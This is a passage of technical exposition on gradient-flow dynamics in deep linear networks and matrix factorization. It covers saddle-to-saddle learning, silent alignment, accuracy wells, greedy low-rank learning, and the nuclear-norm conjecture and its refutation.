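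Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether the same thing happens without whitened inputs and aligned weights. They allowed any smooth convex loss on the product matrix, drew the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution, and scaled them by a factor α that they let shrink to zero. The time to leave the origin then grows without limit, like log(1/α) at depth 2 and like α^(−(N−2)) at depth N > 2, so they measured time from the moment of escape and studied the path from there.

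Near the origin, the loss is approximately linear in W, with its slope given by the gradient at W = 0. This approximation decreases fastest when every factor grows as a rank-one matrix and the product aligns with the strongest singular pair of that gradient. Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient flow first escapes the origin along such a path. Their theorem assumes that the gradient's largest singular value is unique, but it does not require balanced initial weights. Up to a rotation of the hidden layers, the wide network then moves exactly like a network with one hidden unit per layer. It approaches a critical point of that narrow network, which is a saddle of the wide one unless it already minimises the loss. The theorem holds with probability 1 for depths 2 and 3. For greater depths, they could guarantee only a probability of at least 1/2, because they could not rule out the flow getting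 stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

They conjecture that the flow then leaves the rank-one saddle along the path of a network with two hidden units per layer, approaches a rank-two saddle, and continues in this way until it reaches a global minimum. Training would amount to a greedy search that tries rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, stopping at the first rank that fits. The loss curves in their simulations had this staircase shape, with three plateaus, for example, when a depth-4 network learned a rank-3 matrix from some of its entries.

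Two difficulties prevented a proof of the conjecture. First, Gaussian initialisation makes the weights unlikely to leave the origin in an exceptional direction, but nothing comparable randomises their arrival at the next saddle, so they might approach it along a bad direction. Adding a little noise to the weights there would remove this problem. The second difficulty arises only at depth 3 or more, where the loss at the origin is flat to high order in every direction, while at a later saddle it curves upward in some directions and is flat in others. The analysis of the first escape therefore does not carry over directly.

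Two-layer networks allow a complete result under stronger assumptions. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) assumed whitened inputs and started one factor at zero and the other with random perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ. They proved that, if the hidden layer is wide enough, the product at time c·log(1/ρ) contains every mode stronger than 1/(2c) at full strength and none of the others as ρ goes to zero. Modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25 thus switch on at c = 0.125, 0.5 and 2. Martin and colleagues note that earlier work had already described this staircase in two-layer linear networks. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem.

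### Learning directions while the loss is flat

The solution of Saxe and colleagues assumes that the weights are aligned with the modes from the start. It still describes networks with random initial weights fairly well, because their weights align with the modes during the first plateau. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment because it barely changes the loss.

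At depth 2, as the formula for the turning rates implied, the directions can settle while the modes are still tiny. Near the origin, with whitened inputs and a map M to learn, the equations for the weights reduce to

dW_1/dt ≈ W_2ᵀM,  dW_2/dt ≈ M W_1ᵀ.

These equations are linear in the weights, so the weights align in a time of about 1/s, however small they are at the start. The loss falls noticeably only once the product is large enough, which takes a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/u_0. Suppose the mode of strength 4 starts at 0.000001. By time 0.5, it has grown 55-fold and the mode of strength 1 has grown less than threefold, so the weights have already turned strongly toward the leading mode. The learned strength of that mode is still only 0.00005, and the loss has fallen by about 0.0002 from 8.5.

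Separating the two processes for all modes at once is harder. The weakest mode takes a time of about 1/s_min to align, which must be much shorter than the delay before the strongest mode is learned. For strengths from 0.25 to 4, Atanasov and colleagues' condition requires u_0 to be far below 0.0000005. At u_0 = 0.001, the network learns its strongest mode before the weakest has finished aligning.

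At depth 3 or more, weak modes also turn slowly. Atanasov and colleagues found that, as the initial weights shrink, the alignment time and the learning time in these networks grow at the same rate. In their depth-3 simulations, alignment still came first, but smaller initial weights did not widen the relative gap between the two times.

Correlated inputs weaken the effect further. The early equations contain the correlation between inputs and outputs instead of M, so the weights first align with a different direction from the one they finally need. They then have to turn again while the loss is falling, so alignment is no longer silent.

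Martin and colleagues followed both processes in a two-layer network whose input, hidden and output dimensions all grow in proportion, so the network learns very many modes. In the limit of small initial weights, the singular directions of the product start to align with those of M at times that do not depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. How fast they align depends on the gaps between the strengths. The squared error in the space spanned by the k strongest directions falls at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the strengths of modes k and k + 1. If the strengths form a continuum, the bound falls only like 1/t.

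With so many modes, the loss curve no longer looks like a staircase. The threshold 1/(2c) sweeps continuously down the range of strengths, and the network learns each mode as the threshold passes it. The loss therefore declines smoothly even though each individual mode still plateaus before rising steeply, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against mode-by-mode learning. At any moment in this phase, the remaining loss comes entirely from modes below the threshold, so training time limits the rank. These results describe a limit that takes extreme values to approach. Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10^(−40) to simulate the moving threshold.

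### An earlier stage, visible only in the accuracy

Classification accuracy can change while the loss stays flat. A classifier picks the class with the highest output, so multiplying all the outputs by 0.000001 changes none of its decisions. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, tracked accuracy in networks trained from very small weights and repeatedly found that it rose quickly, then collapsed, and recovered only much later. The rise happened while the loss was flat, and accuracy was usually lowest at about the time the loss began to fall.

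For two-layer linear networks, they explain the rise and the collapse with one formula. Averaged over the random initial weights, the tiny early product is proportional to

Σ_r sinh(2 s_r t) u_r v_rᵀ.

For small t, sinh(2st) is close to 2st, so the modes appear in the same proportions as in the map to be learned. With strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25, their ratio at time 0.05 is about 16 : 4 : 1. The network then classifies inputs the same way as the fully trained one, although its outputs are close to zero. By time 1, exponential growth has changed the ratio to about 2,860 : 7 : 1, and the classifications depend on the strongest mode alone. Gusev and colleagues proved that in wide networks, accuracy first reaches that of the full map and then moves to that of the map's strongest part, while the change in loss remains negligible. Accuracy drops if the strongest part classifies less accurately than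 the full map, as it did on the standard image datasets they examined.

In an extreme case, accuracy collapses completely. Suppose each of p inputs belongs to a class drawn at random from p possible classes, and each input and each class has its own coordinate. The strength of a class's mode is then the square root of its number of inputs. In the limit of large p, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0, then returns to 100% for good, provided that the hidden layer has more than about 0.63p units.

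The averaged formula does not show this collapse, because the average product classifies every input correctly throughout. The errors come from small random overlaps between the weight vectors of different modes. For an input whose class has strength s, the correct output grows like e^(2st). The wrong output for a competing class with a larger strength s′ starts about √H times smaller, where H is the number of hidden units, but grows like e^((s+s′)t), so it can eventually overtake the correct one. This is compatible with silent alignment, since a slight misalignment in a strong mode can outweigh a mode thousands of times weaker.

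If the classes form a permutation, with exactly one input each, all strengths are equal and no output can outgrow another in this way. Gusev and colleagues also proved that accuracy never falls in wide two-layer networks in this case. A single-layer model trained directly on W cannot have a deep well either, because its accuracy can drop at most by the error rate of the final solution. In their MNIST experiments, linear networks of depth 2 and 3 showed clear wells, while the single-layer model did not. ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also showed clear wells, and on CIFAR-10 test accuracy closely followed training accuracy.

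These results qualify the idea that a network learns the simplest part of a map first. The strongest mode is the first to reach a visible size, but before that the network can already be an accurate classifier that uses all the modes, at a scale too small to affect the loss. For depth 3 and beyond, Gusev and colleagues proved the rise and the subsequent reduction to one mode. Their proof uses the first-escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues, so for depths above 3 it guarantees the result only with probability at least 1/2. They could prove the recovery only for aligned starts, because no known theorem prevents a randomly initialised deep network from ending at a critical point whose rank is too low. Their theory also does not cover a well they observed when a depth-3 network learned a permutation, where all the modes have the same strength.

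## Why does training pick a low-rank matrix when many matrices fit the data?

If the data determine the map completely, gradient flow passes close to matrices of rank 1, 2 and so on, but it ends at the least-squares solution, as any other working optimiser would. An underdetermined problem has many solutions, and the path can determine which one training reaches. If one of the low-rank matrices along the way already fits the data, the gradient vanishes there and training stops.

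### Low rank along the way

*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) relates the matrices that a network with one hidden layer passes through during training to reduced-rank regression, which is least squares with a cap on the rank of the map. Suppose mode i has input-output correlation c_i, and the inputs have variance λ_i along its input direction. If every mode starts with strength e^(−δ) in both factors, then for large δ the strength of mode i jumps from zero to its final value, c_i/λ_i, at about time δ/c_i. After k jumps the product has rank k, and Gidel and colleagues identify it with the best rank-k fit.

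That identification also requires two orderings of the modes to agree. Training learns the modes with the largest c_i first, whereas the best rank-k fit keeps those with the largest c_i²/λ_i. The orderings agree for whitened inputs and for autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, but they can differ in other cases. For example, suppose one mode has c = 1 and λ = 10, and another has c = 0.9 and λ = 1. Training starts with the first mode, which lowers the loss by only 0.05, although the second would lower it by 0.405.

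Instead of whitened inputs, Gidel and colleagues assume that the input covariance is nearly diagonal in the input directions of the modes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured departures from this assumption of about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for the much larger ImageNet, compared with departures from whitened inputs of about 0.7 for all three. Their assumption is clearly more realistic, but for weights that start at e^(−δ), their limit theorem requires the departure to be at most e^(−δ² ln δ). When δ is 5, the weights start at about 0.007 and this bound is less than 10^(−17), so the theorem does not strictly cover any of the three datasets.

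These statements describe a limit, but Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how low the rank is at a given time from a given start. They took a fully observed symmetric target and started every factor at α times the identity. They measured effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, a simpler definition than the one given earlier that serves the same purpose. For a target without negative eigenvalues, they derived explicit time windows in which the effective rank of the product stays close to that of the best rank-L approximation of the target. The window for rank L opens once the L leading modes are nearly complete and closes when the next mode becomes noticeable.

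In one of their runs, the target was a 200-by-200 matrix of rank 3 with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the network had depth 2, and α and the step size were both 0.01. The effective rank fell from 200 at the identity initialization to a plateau at 1, then rose to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6. The logistic formula from the last section predicts that the three modes reach half strength at about 58, 108 and 461 steps. At step 250 it gives strengths of 10.0, 5.0 and 0.015, so the product is very nearly the best rank-2 approximation of the target.

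Chou and colleagues concede that this is hardly regularisation, because the target is the only minimiser. The windows become useful if the target is a low-rank matrix plus noise. Such a target has full rank, and training eventually fits the noise too, but stopping inside the right window gives a low-rank matrix with less noise. Chou and colleagues still saw the plateaus when they added random noise whose largest singular value was 5% of the target's.

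Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, turned this observation into a theorem. They first showed that a window exists at depth 2 if the leading eigenvalues are far enough apart, there is a gap between the L-th eigenvalue and the next, and both α and the step size are small enough. They then added to the target a symmetric noise matrix E, whose largest singular value is ‖E‖. If the noisy target still has a window, then inside it the effective rank differs from that of the noiseless rank-L approximation by at most 2L‖E‖/λ_1, plus terms that shrink with a smaller initialization and a tighter tolerance. Here λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue of the noiseless target.

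For a 3-by-3 target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, noise of size 0.5 and L = 2, this bound is 0.2, while the effective rank is 1.5. Wang and Chou also bound the distance between the rank-2 part of the product and the rank-2 part of the noiseless target. Here that bound is about 10.7, nearly as large as the rank-2 part of the target, which has size 11.2 in the same norm. At this noise level, the theorem therefore constrains the effective rank fairly well but guarantees little about the matrix.

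### The simplest underdetermined problem

These results do not establish where training ends when some entries are missing, and their reasoning does not carry over directly. It relied on the gradient keeping the singular directions of the target, so that each mode has its own equation. In matrix completion, the gradient is zero at every hidden entry and its singular directions change as W grows, so we cannot use a fixed list of modes to predict what the network will learn next.

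This difficulty disappears in the single-measurement case of Arora, Hu and colleagues, from which the earlier comparison of two modes with unequal pulls came. There the gradient is always a multiple of one matrix A, which holds the weights of the measured sum. Once the directions of W have settled on those of A, the law for the mode strengths becomes

dσ_r/dt = N σ_r^(2−2/N) ρ_r e(t).

Here ρ_r is the singular value of A that belongs to mode r, and e(t) is the remaining error. Dividing by the power of σ_r and integrating leaves a function of σ_r alone on the left, and ρ_r times an integral common to all modes on the right. The common integral cancels when we compare two modes. Let both start at u_0, and let κ = ρ_2/ρ_1 be less than 1. Then

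- at depth 1, σ_2 − u_0 = κ(σ_1 − u_0);
- at depth 2, σ_2/u_0 = (σ_1/u_0)^κ;
- at depth 3 or more, u_0^(−q) − σ_2^(−q) = κ(u_0^(−q) − σ_1^(−q)), with q = 1 − 2/N.

Together with the measurement itself, these formulas give the end point. Take a 2-by-2 matrix whose only known property is that its top-left entry plus half its bottom-right entry equals 1, so that κ = ½. If the product starts at u_0 times the identity, it stays diagonal, and training ends with these two entries on the diagonal:

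| Depth | u_0 = 0.01 | u_0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 and 0.098 | 0.995 and 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.98 and 0.044 | 0.9997 and 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.98 and 0.033 | 0.9998 and 0.0004 |

Every solution in the table fits the data perfectly. The single-layer model ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, which has rank 2, and starting from smaller weights does not change this. The factored models end near the matrix with 1 and 0 on the diagonal, which has rank 1. Adding the second and third factors makes most of the difference, and adding a fourth changes little.

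The measurement also affects how close the end point comes to rank 1. With κ = 0.9 and u_0 = 0.0001, depth 2 ends at 0.73 and 0.30, which is hardly low-rank, while depth 3 ends at 0.97 and 0.035. This example cannot show that training favours low rank itself, because the rank-1 solution here also has the smallest nuclear norm.

### Greedy low-rank learning

With several measurements, the gradient changes direction during training. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, nevertheless described the whole training path at depth 2. They study symmetric products W = UUᵀ, where U is a square matrix, so W can have any rank. This makes W positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The restriction loses little generality, because stacking the two factors of an ordinary product into one taller matrix turns the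 general problem into a symmetric one.

The 2-by-2 completion problem from the start, with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), shows the mechanism. While W is tiny, the gradient hardly differs from its value at zero, and gradient flow reads

dU/dt ≈ QU,  Q = −∇ℓ(0).

For matrix completion, Q is the table of known entries with zeros in the gaps, here with rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). This equation is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The part of W along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ scales as e^(2μt). Q has eigenvalues 2.56 and −1.56, so W grows along the eigenvector (0.79, 0.62) and shrinks in the perpendicular direction. By the time W is no longer small, it is almost exactly rank 1.

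The linear approximation then breaks down, but W remains close to rank 1, so it moves much as it would if U had a single column. For a single column (a, b), the equations are

da/dt = a(1 − a²) + b(2 − ab),  db/dt = a(2 − ab).

Apart from the origin, the column can come to rest only at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), which give the same product. Its direction therefore turns by about 25 degrees, from (0.79, 0.62) toward (0.45, 0.89). The top-left entry of W overshoots to about 1.45 before falling back to 1, while the hidden entry keeps rising to 4. The loss is then zero, and training has found the rank-1 completion, even though the completion with hidden entry 1 has a smaller nuclear norm.

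If no rank-1 matrix fits, W settles for a long time near the best rank-1 point it can reach, W_1. Since W_1 is a critical point, the gradient there is zero along the direction already in use, but nonzero along new directions. The tiny components of W in those new directions go through another round of power iteration, now with −∇ℓ(W_1) in place of Q. The component along the leading eigenvector again grows fastest, the rank rises to 2, and both directions readjust together.

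Li and colleagues wrote this process down as an algorithm of its own, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with W = 0 and a matrix U that has no columns.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(W). If it is zero or negative, stop, because W already has the lowest loss of any positive semidefinite matrix.
3. Otherwise, append a very small multiple of the corresponding eigenvector to U as a new column.
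4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it reaches a critical point, then return to step 2.

Step 4 distinguishes this algorithm from older greedy methods. Rank-1 matrix pursuit, for example, picks new directions by the same rule but then adjusts only their coefficients. In the 2-by-2 problem, it could not change the direction (0.79, 0.62) to (0.45, 0.89), so it would need more than one direction to fit data that a rank-1 matrix fits. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods on low-rank targets, their algorithm recovered the target better, though it can take more computation.

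### How much of the equivalence is a theorem

The claim is that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows the same path as greedy low-rank learning. Li and colleagues proved this for the first phase under two assumptions. First, the largest eigenvalue μ_1 of Q must be positive and strictly larger than the next one, μ_2. Second, the share of the starting matrix that lies along the leading eigenvector must not vanish as the matrix shrinks to zero. Starting from ever smaller multiples of the identity satisfies the second assumption.

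The proof requires W to stay small long enough for power iteration to single out one direction, because the linear approximation fails once W is large. Suppose μ_1 is twice μ_2, and W starts at 10^(−6) in both directions. When the leading part reaches 0.01, the other part is at 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. From a start of 10^(−10), the ratio at the same point would be 10,000. A small enough start therefore always leaves enough time, but it may have to be very small. In the theorem, the distance between the two paths shrinks like the size of the start raised to the power (μ_1 − μ_2)/(3μ_1 − μ_2). With μ_1 twice μ_2, this power is 0.2, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a start 100,000 times smaller.

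Following the rank-1 path for a fixed time does not determine where training ends. To determine the endpoint, Li and colleagues assume that the loss is analytic, as the squared loss is, and that the rank-1 path stays bounded. If that path ends at a global minimum, the endpoint of gradient flow approaches the same matrix as the initial weights shrink to zero. This result applies to the 2-by-2 problem, where the hidden entry tends to 4.

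Less has been proved about the later phases. Gradient flow from a random start ends at a saddle with probability zero, so if W_1 does not minimise the loss, the weights must eventually leave it. Li and colleagues proved that the weights leave along the algorithm's path if they come close enough to W_1 and arrive with a large enough share in the new leading direction. They expect these conditions to hold in all but exceptional cases but have not proved it. The conjecture of Jacot and colleagues about later saddles was left unproved because of the same gap.

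Even if gradient flow were fully proven equivalent to greedy low-rank learning, it would not always find the lowest-rank solution, because greedy low-rank learning is a heuristic. A phase can end at a rank-r matrix that fits the data best only among nearby rank-r matrices, while a different rank-r matrix fits the data exactly. The next phase then raises the rank unnecessarily. Some such failures are expected, since finding the lowest-rank solution is intractable in general.

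The numerical evidence for the later phases is good on small problems. Li and colleagues generated a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, revealed 30% of its entries, and ran gradient descent at depth 2 from 20 random starts at each of several initial scales. As the initial scale shrank, the gradient descent paths approached the greedy algorithm's path through all three phases. Deeper networks passed near the same critical points, and at practical initial scales they came much closer to them than the depth-2 network did.

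### Completing larger matrices at different depths

In 2019, before this theory was developed, Arora, Hu and colleagues ran the best-known test of the low-rank bias. They generated random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, hid most of the entries, and trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 on the rest. The hidden layers had width 100. The initial weights were random, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the step size was also 0.001.

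When many entries were visible, all three depths recovered the hidden ones well. When few were visible, depths 3 and 4 had a much smaller error on the hidden entries than depth 2. In that case, every network ended at a matrix of low effective rank, even where this meant a larger nuclear norm, and depth 3 reached a lower effective rank than depth 2. Depth 4 gave practically the same results as depth 3, much as in the single-measurement table.

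Arora, Hu and colleagues also tracked the singular values during training on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 visible entries, about twice the 975 numbers needed to specify such a matrix. In the factored models, the singular values rose along S-shaped curves, and the final matrix had a few large singular values and many small ones. At depth 3, the switch from slow to fast growth was sharper than at depth 2, and the gap between the large and small values was wider. In a single-layer model trained on the same entries, the singular values did not separate into faster and slower ones.

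In these tests the hidden matrix really did have low rank, so a bias toward low rank was bound to help whenever it was strong enough. A less artificial test used MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings that forms a table of 943 viewers by 1,682 films. The networks were trained on 10,000 of the ratings, about 0.6% of the table. The singular values behaved as before, and the deeper networks again ended at matrices of lower effective rank. The bias therefore appears on real data as well, but this comparison tracked only singular values and didn't test whether the lower-rank tables predicted the missing ratings any better.

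## Can the bias be described as making some norm small?

So far, predicting which low-rank matrix training reaches has required following its whole path. A shorter description would be that the end point has the smallest value of some quantity among all matrices that fit the data. For gradient descent on W itself, starting from zero, that quantity is the sum of squared entries. Each step only adds multiples of the measurement matrices A_i, which hold the weights of the measured sums, so the end point is a combination of them. Any other matrix that fits the data differs from the end point by a matrix perpendicular to every A_i, so its sum of squared entries is larger by Pythagoras' theorem.

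### The nuclear norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that for a product of two factors, the norm being minimised is the nuclear norm. Their formal statement concerns symmetric products W = UUᵀ, where U is square and gradient flow starts at α times a fixed full-rank matrix. They conjectured that if the end points of training approach a limit that fits the data as α shrinks to zero, that limit has the smallest nuclear norm of any positive semidefinite matrix that fits.

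The restriction to positive semidefinite matrices matters. In the 2-by-2 problem with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), symmetric training ends with hidden entry 4 and nuclear norm 5. A hidden entry of 1 gives a smaller nuclear norm, 4, but the resulting matrix has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so it isn't positive semidefinite. A positive semidefinite completion needs a hidden entry of at least 4, and 4 gives the smallest nuclear norm among these, so the example agrees with the conjecture.

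The numerical evidence was broad. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues recovered a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 quite accurately from 300 random measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. With 25 measurements recovery was impossible, but the nuclear norm of the solution was still close to the minimum. They also tested all 15 ways of observing four of the six distinct entries in a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix, with 10,000 combinations of values for each. With small initializations, the largest excess over the minimum nuclear norm was within numerical error.

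On the MovieLens ratings, the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the training data is 8,391. Gradient descent on two factors reached 8,876, and gradient descent on W reached 20,912. The factored solution had a slightly lower test error than the minimum nuclear norm solution, 0.263 against 0.288. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues cautioned that this run approximated gradient flow only coarsely. They also saw gaps in some simulations and acknowledged that the conjecture might need to be weakened because of them.

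### Two settings with a proof

They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair, and for starts at a multiple of the identity, u_0 I. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors. The gradient is a combination of the A_i, so W keeps these eigenvectors throughout training and only its eigenvalues w_k change. They follow

ln(w_k/u_0) = Σ_i s_i a_ik,

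where a_ik is the eigenvalue of A_i in direction k, and s_i is proportional to the error on measurement i, added up over training. Now divide both sides by ln(1/u_0) and let u_0 shrink to zero. Write ν_i for the limit of s_i/ln(1/u_0). If w_k stays positive, then Σ_i ν_i a_ik = 1. If w_k vanishes, the sum is at most 1. The matrix Σ_i ν_i A_i therefore has no eigenvalue above 1, and it equals 1 in every direction that W uses.

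For any positive semidefinite matrix V that fits the data, the nuclear norm equals the trace, which is at least as large as the inner product of V with Σ_i ν_i A_i. That inner product is Σ_i ν_i y_i, where the y_i are the measured values, so it is the same for every V that fits. The trace of W equals this inner product, so no such V has a smaller nuclear norm than W.

Matrix completion rarely meets the assumption, because measurements of two entries in the same row or column do not commute. The eigenvectors of W then turn during training, and the order in which the errors act on W matters. Alternating quickly between small steps along A_1, A_2, −A_1 and −A_2 could push W in a direction that no combination of A_1 and A_2 would produce. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues expected this effect to be negligible, because the errors change smoothly in actual training.

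A second proof, in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017), assumes the restricted isometry property instead of commuting measurements. This property requires that, for every matrix X of sufficiently low rank, the average squared measurement of X lies within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of its squared entries. The measurements of a nonzero low-rank matrix therefore cannot all be zero. For a d-by-d matrix of rank r, on the order of dr² random measurements are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

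On low-rank matrices, the loss then behaves almost as if every entry were visible, so training keeps W approximately low-rank and approaches the true matrix. Li, Ma and Zhang bound the squared error by a quantity proportional to the initial scale. The bound holds over a range of training times that grows as the initial scale shrinks, so they see no need to stop early when that scale is small. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023) extended this kind of guarantee to products of two different factors with small random initialization.

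Li, Ma and Zhang presented their theorem as resolving the conjecture for such measurements. However, the true matrix in their setting has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm of all the positive semidefinite matrices that fit, so the theorem cannot show which of the two training favours. It also doesn't cover matrix completion, because every measurement of a rank-1 matrix is zero if its only nonzero entry is hidden.

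### The same theorem at every depth

If two factors lead to the nuclear norm, one might expect deeper products to lead to something closer to rank. The natural candidate for the quantity being made small is the sum of all squared weights. In a balanced network this equals N Σ_r σ_r^(2/N), because each factor has the mode strengths σ_r^(1/N). At depth 2 it is twice the nuclear norm. As N grows, σ^(2/N) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, so Σ_r σ_r^(2/N) approaches the number of nonzero modes, which is the rank.

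Arora, Hu and colleagues proved in 2019 that this candidate fails. When the measurements commute and training starts from a multiple of the identity, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. In a 2-by-2 version of their example, both diagonal entries are observed to be 1 and the off-diagonal entries are hidden. W stays diagonal during training and ends at the identity matrix, whose mode strengths are 1 and 1. The matrix of ones also fits the observations, with strengths 2 and 0, so both matrices have nuclear norm 2. At depth 4, the candidate is the sum of the square roots of the strengths, which is 2 for the identity and about 1.41 for the matrix of ones, so training does not minimise it.

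The theorem implies that depth makes no difference, but it did in the matrix completion experiments of the previous section. Arora, Hu and colleagues also computed the minimum nuclear norm solution of each problem. The networks' solutions matched it at all depths when many entries were visible. When few were visible, the networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, and recovered the hidden entries better.

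If this gap came only from starting too far from zero, a smaller initial scale should have closed it. Dividing the scale by 2 and by 4 had no visible effect at depth 3, and at depth 2 it strengthened the tendency toward low rank. Arora, Hu and colleagues suspected that the gaps in the 2017 simulations had the same cause, and that measuring the effective rank in those simulations would have shown it to be lower.

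### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem where low rank and small norms pull in opposite directions. The first row is (?, 1) and the second row is (1, 0). The hidden entry can take any value:

| Hidden entry | Singular values | Effective rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
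| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 1.06 | 10.20 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 1.001 | 100.02 |

No completion has rank 1, but completions with a large hidden entry come arbitrarily close to it.

The sign of the determinant decides what training does. Every exact solution has determinant ? × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Balanced gradient flow cannot change the rank of W in finite time, so a nonzero determinant never reaches zero and keeps its sign. If it is positive at the start, then at all times

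w_11 w_22 > w_12 w_21.

As the loss falls to 0, the right-hand side of the inequality approaches 1 and w_22 approaches 0, so w_11 must grow without limit. When the loss is 0.00005, no observed entry is off by more than 0.01, so the size of w_11 is more than 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. At a hundredth of that loss, it is more than 998. Any norm of a matrix is at least some fixed multiple of the size of its top-left entry, so every norm goes to infinity. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1.

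The argument works at any depth from 2 upward. It applies to half of all random starts, because reversing the signs in one row of a factor reverses the sign of the determinant, and the usual distributions make both starts equally likely. Shrinking the starting weights doesn't help, because it doesn't change the sign. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only depth 2 and starts at a multiple of the identity, but in their experiments the hidden entry also grew as the loss fell for other depths and starts. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) reports the same combination more generally, with the factors becoming approximately low-rank while their size keeps increasing.

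The problem does not depend on solutions at infinity. If the observed entry is 0.01 instead of zero, a positive determinant forces the hidden entry to be at least 100 in the limit. The nuclear norm is then at least 100.01, while setting the hidden entry to 0.01 would give a nuclear norm of 2.

Strictly speaking, neither version refutes the conjecture. No completion is positive semidefinite when an observed diagonal entry is zero and the entry beside it is 1. If the zero is replaced by 0.01, every positive semidefinite completion has a hidden entry of at least 100, just as the hidden entry in the earlier example had to be at least 4.

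### A counterexample to the formal statement

Li, Luo and Lyu closed this gap in 2020 with a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix. The observed entries are w_13 = 1, w_14 = R and w_23 = R, along with their mirror images, where R is greater than 1. In this example, R = 100.

The smallest possible nuclear norm is 4R = 400. For a positive semidefinite matrix, the nuclear norm equals the trace, which is at least 4R because w_11 + w_44 is at least 2w_14 and w_22 + w_33 is at least 2w_23. A rank-2 matrix reaches this value, with w_14, w_23 and all diagonal entries equal to 100.

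Training from a tiny start reaches a different solution. As in the 2-by-2 problem, W first grows along the leading eigenvector of the table of known entries, which here has nearly equal weight on all four coordinates. W then moves as if U had a single column (v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4). Fitting the data requires v_1v_3 = 1, v_1v_4 = 100 and v_2v_3 = 100, and the column ends at (1, 100, 1, 100). This gives W two diagonal entries of 10,000 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

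This matrix is positive semidefinite and finite, and Li, Luo and Lyu's convergence theorem shows that it is the limit of gradient flow as the initialization shrinks to zero. The conjecture is therefore false, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites this example as the formal refutation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also calls the conjecture false, but notes that low-rank recovery holds under the restricted isometry property.

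For R = 100, the starting point must be extremely small to get near the limit. The two leading eigenvalues of the table are 100.5 and 99.5, so the second direction grows almost as fast as the first. By the convergence rate in Li, Luo and Lyu's theorem, making the guaranteed distance to the rank-1 path ten times smaller requires a starting point about 10^202 times smaller. With R = 2 the factor is about 1.3 million, but the two nuclear norms are then only 8 and 10. The example settles a question about limits, but the experiments of Arora, Hu and colleagues are better evidence for what happens at ordinary initial scales.

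### Where a norm does predict the outcome

Describing the bias as making a norm small works much better in classification. Suppose each input x_i has a label y_i of 1 or −1, the network has a single output, and the loss is the logistic loss, Σ_i ln(1 + e^(−y_i W x_i)). Suppose also that some linear map gives every example the correct sign. Scaling up such a map always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The weights therefore grow forever, and only the direction of W remains to be predicted. The margin of a direction is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. Earlier work showed that in a single-layer model, the direction of W approaches the one with the largest margin.

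Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth approach this direction. The weights grow without limit while the conserved differences between neighbouring layers stay fixed, so the network becomes more balanced in relative terms. The last factor is a single row, so it has rank 1. Each earlier factor, divided by its size, must therefore also approach rank 1, with its output direction aligned to the input direction of the next factor.

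For this result, the initial weights need not be small, but they must not be a critical point, and their loss must not exceed that of the zero map. The theorem holds for almost all separable datasets in which the examples nearest to the boundary span the input space. Convergence can be very slow. Vardi notes that for a single-layer model, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

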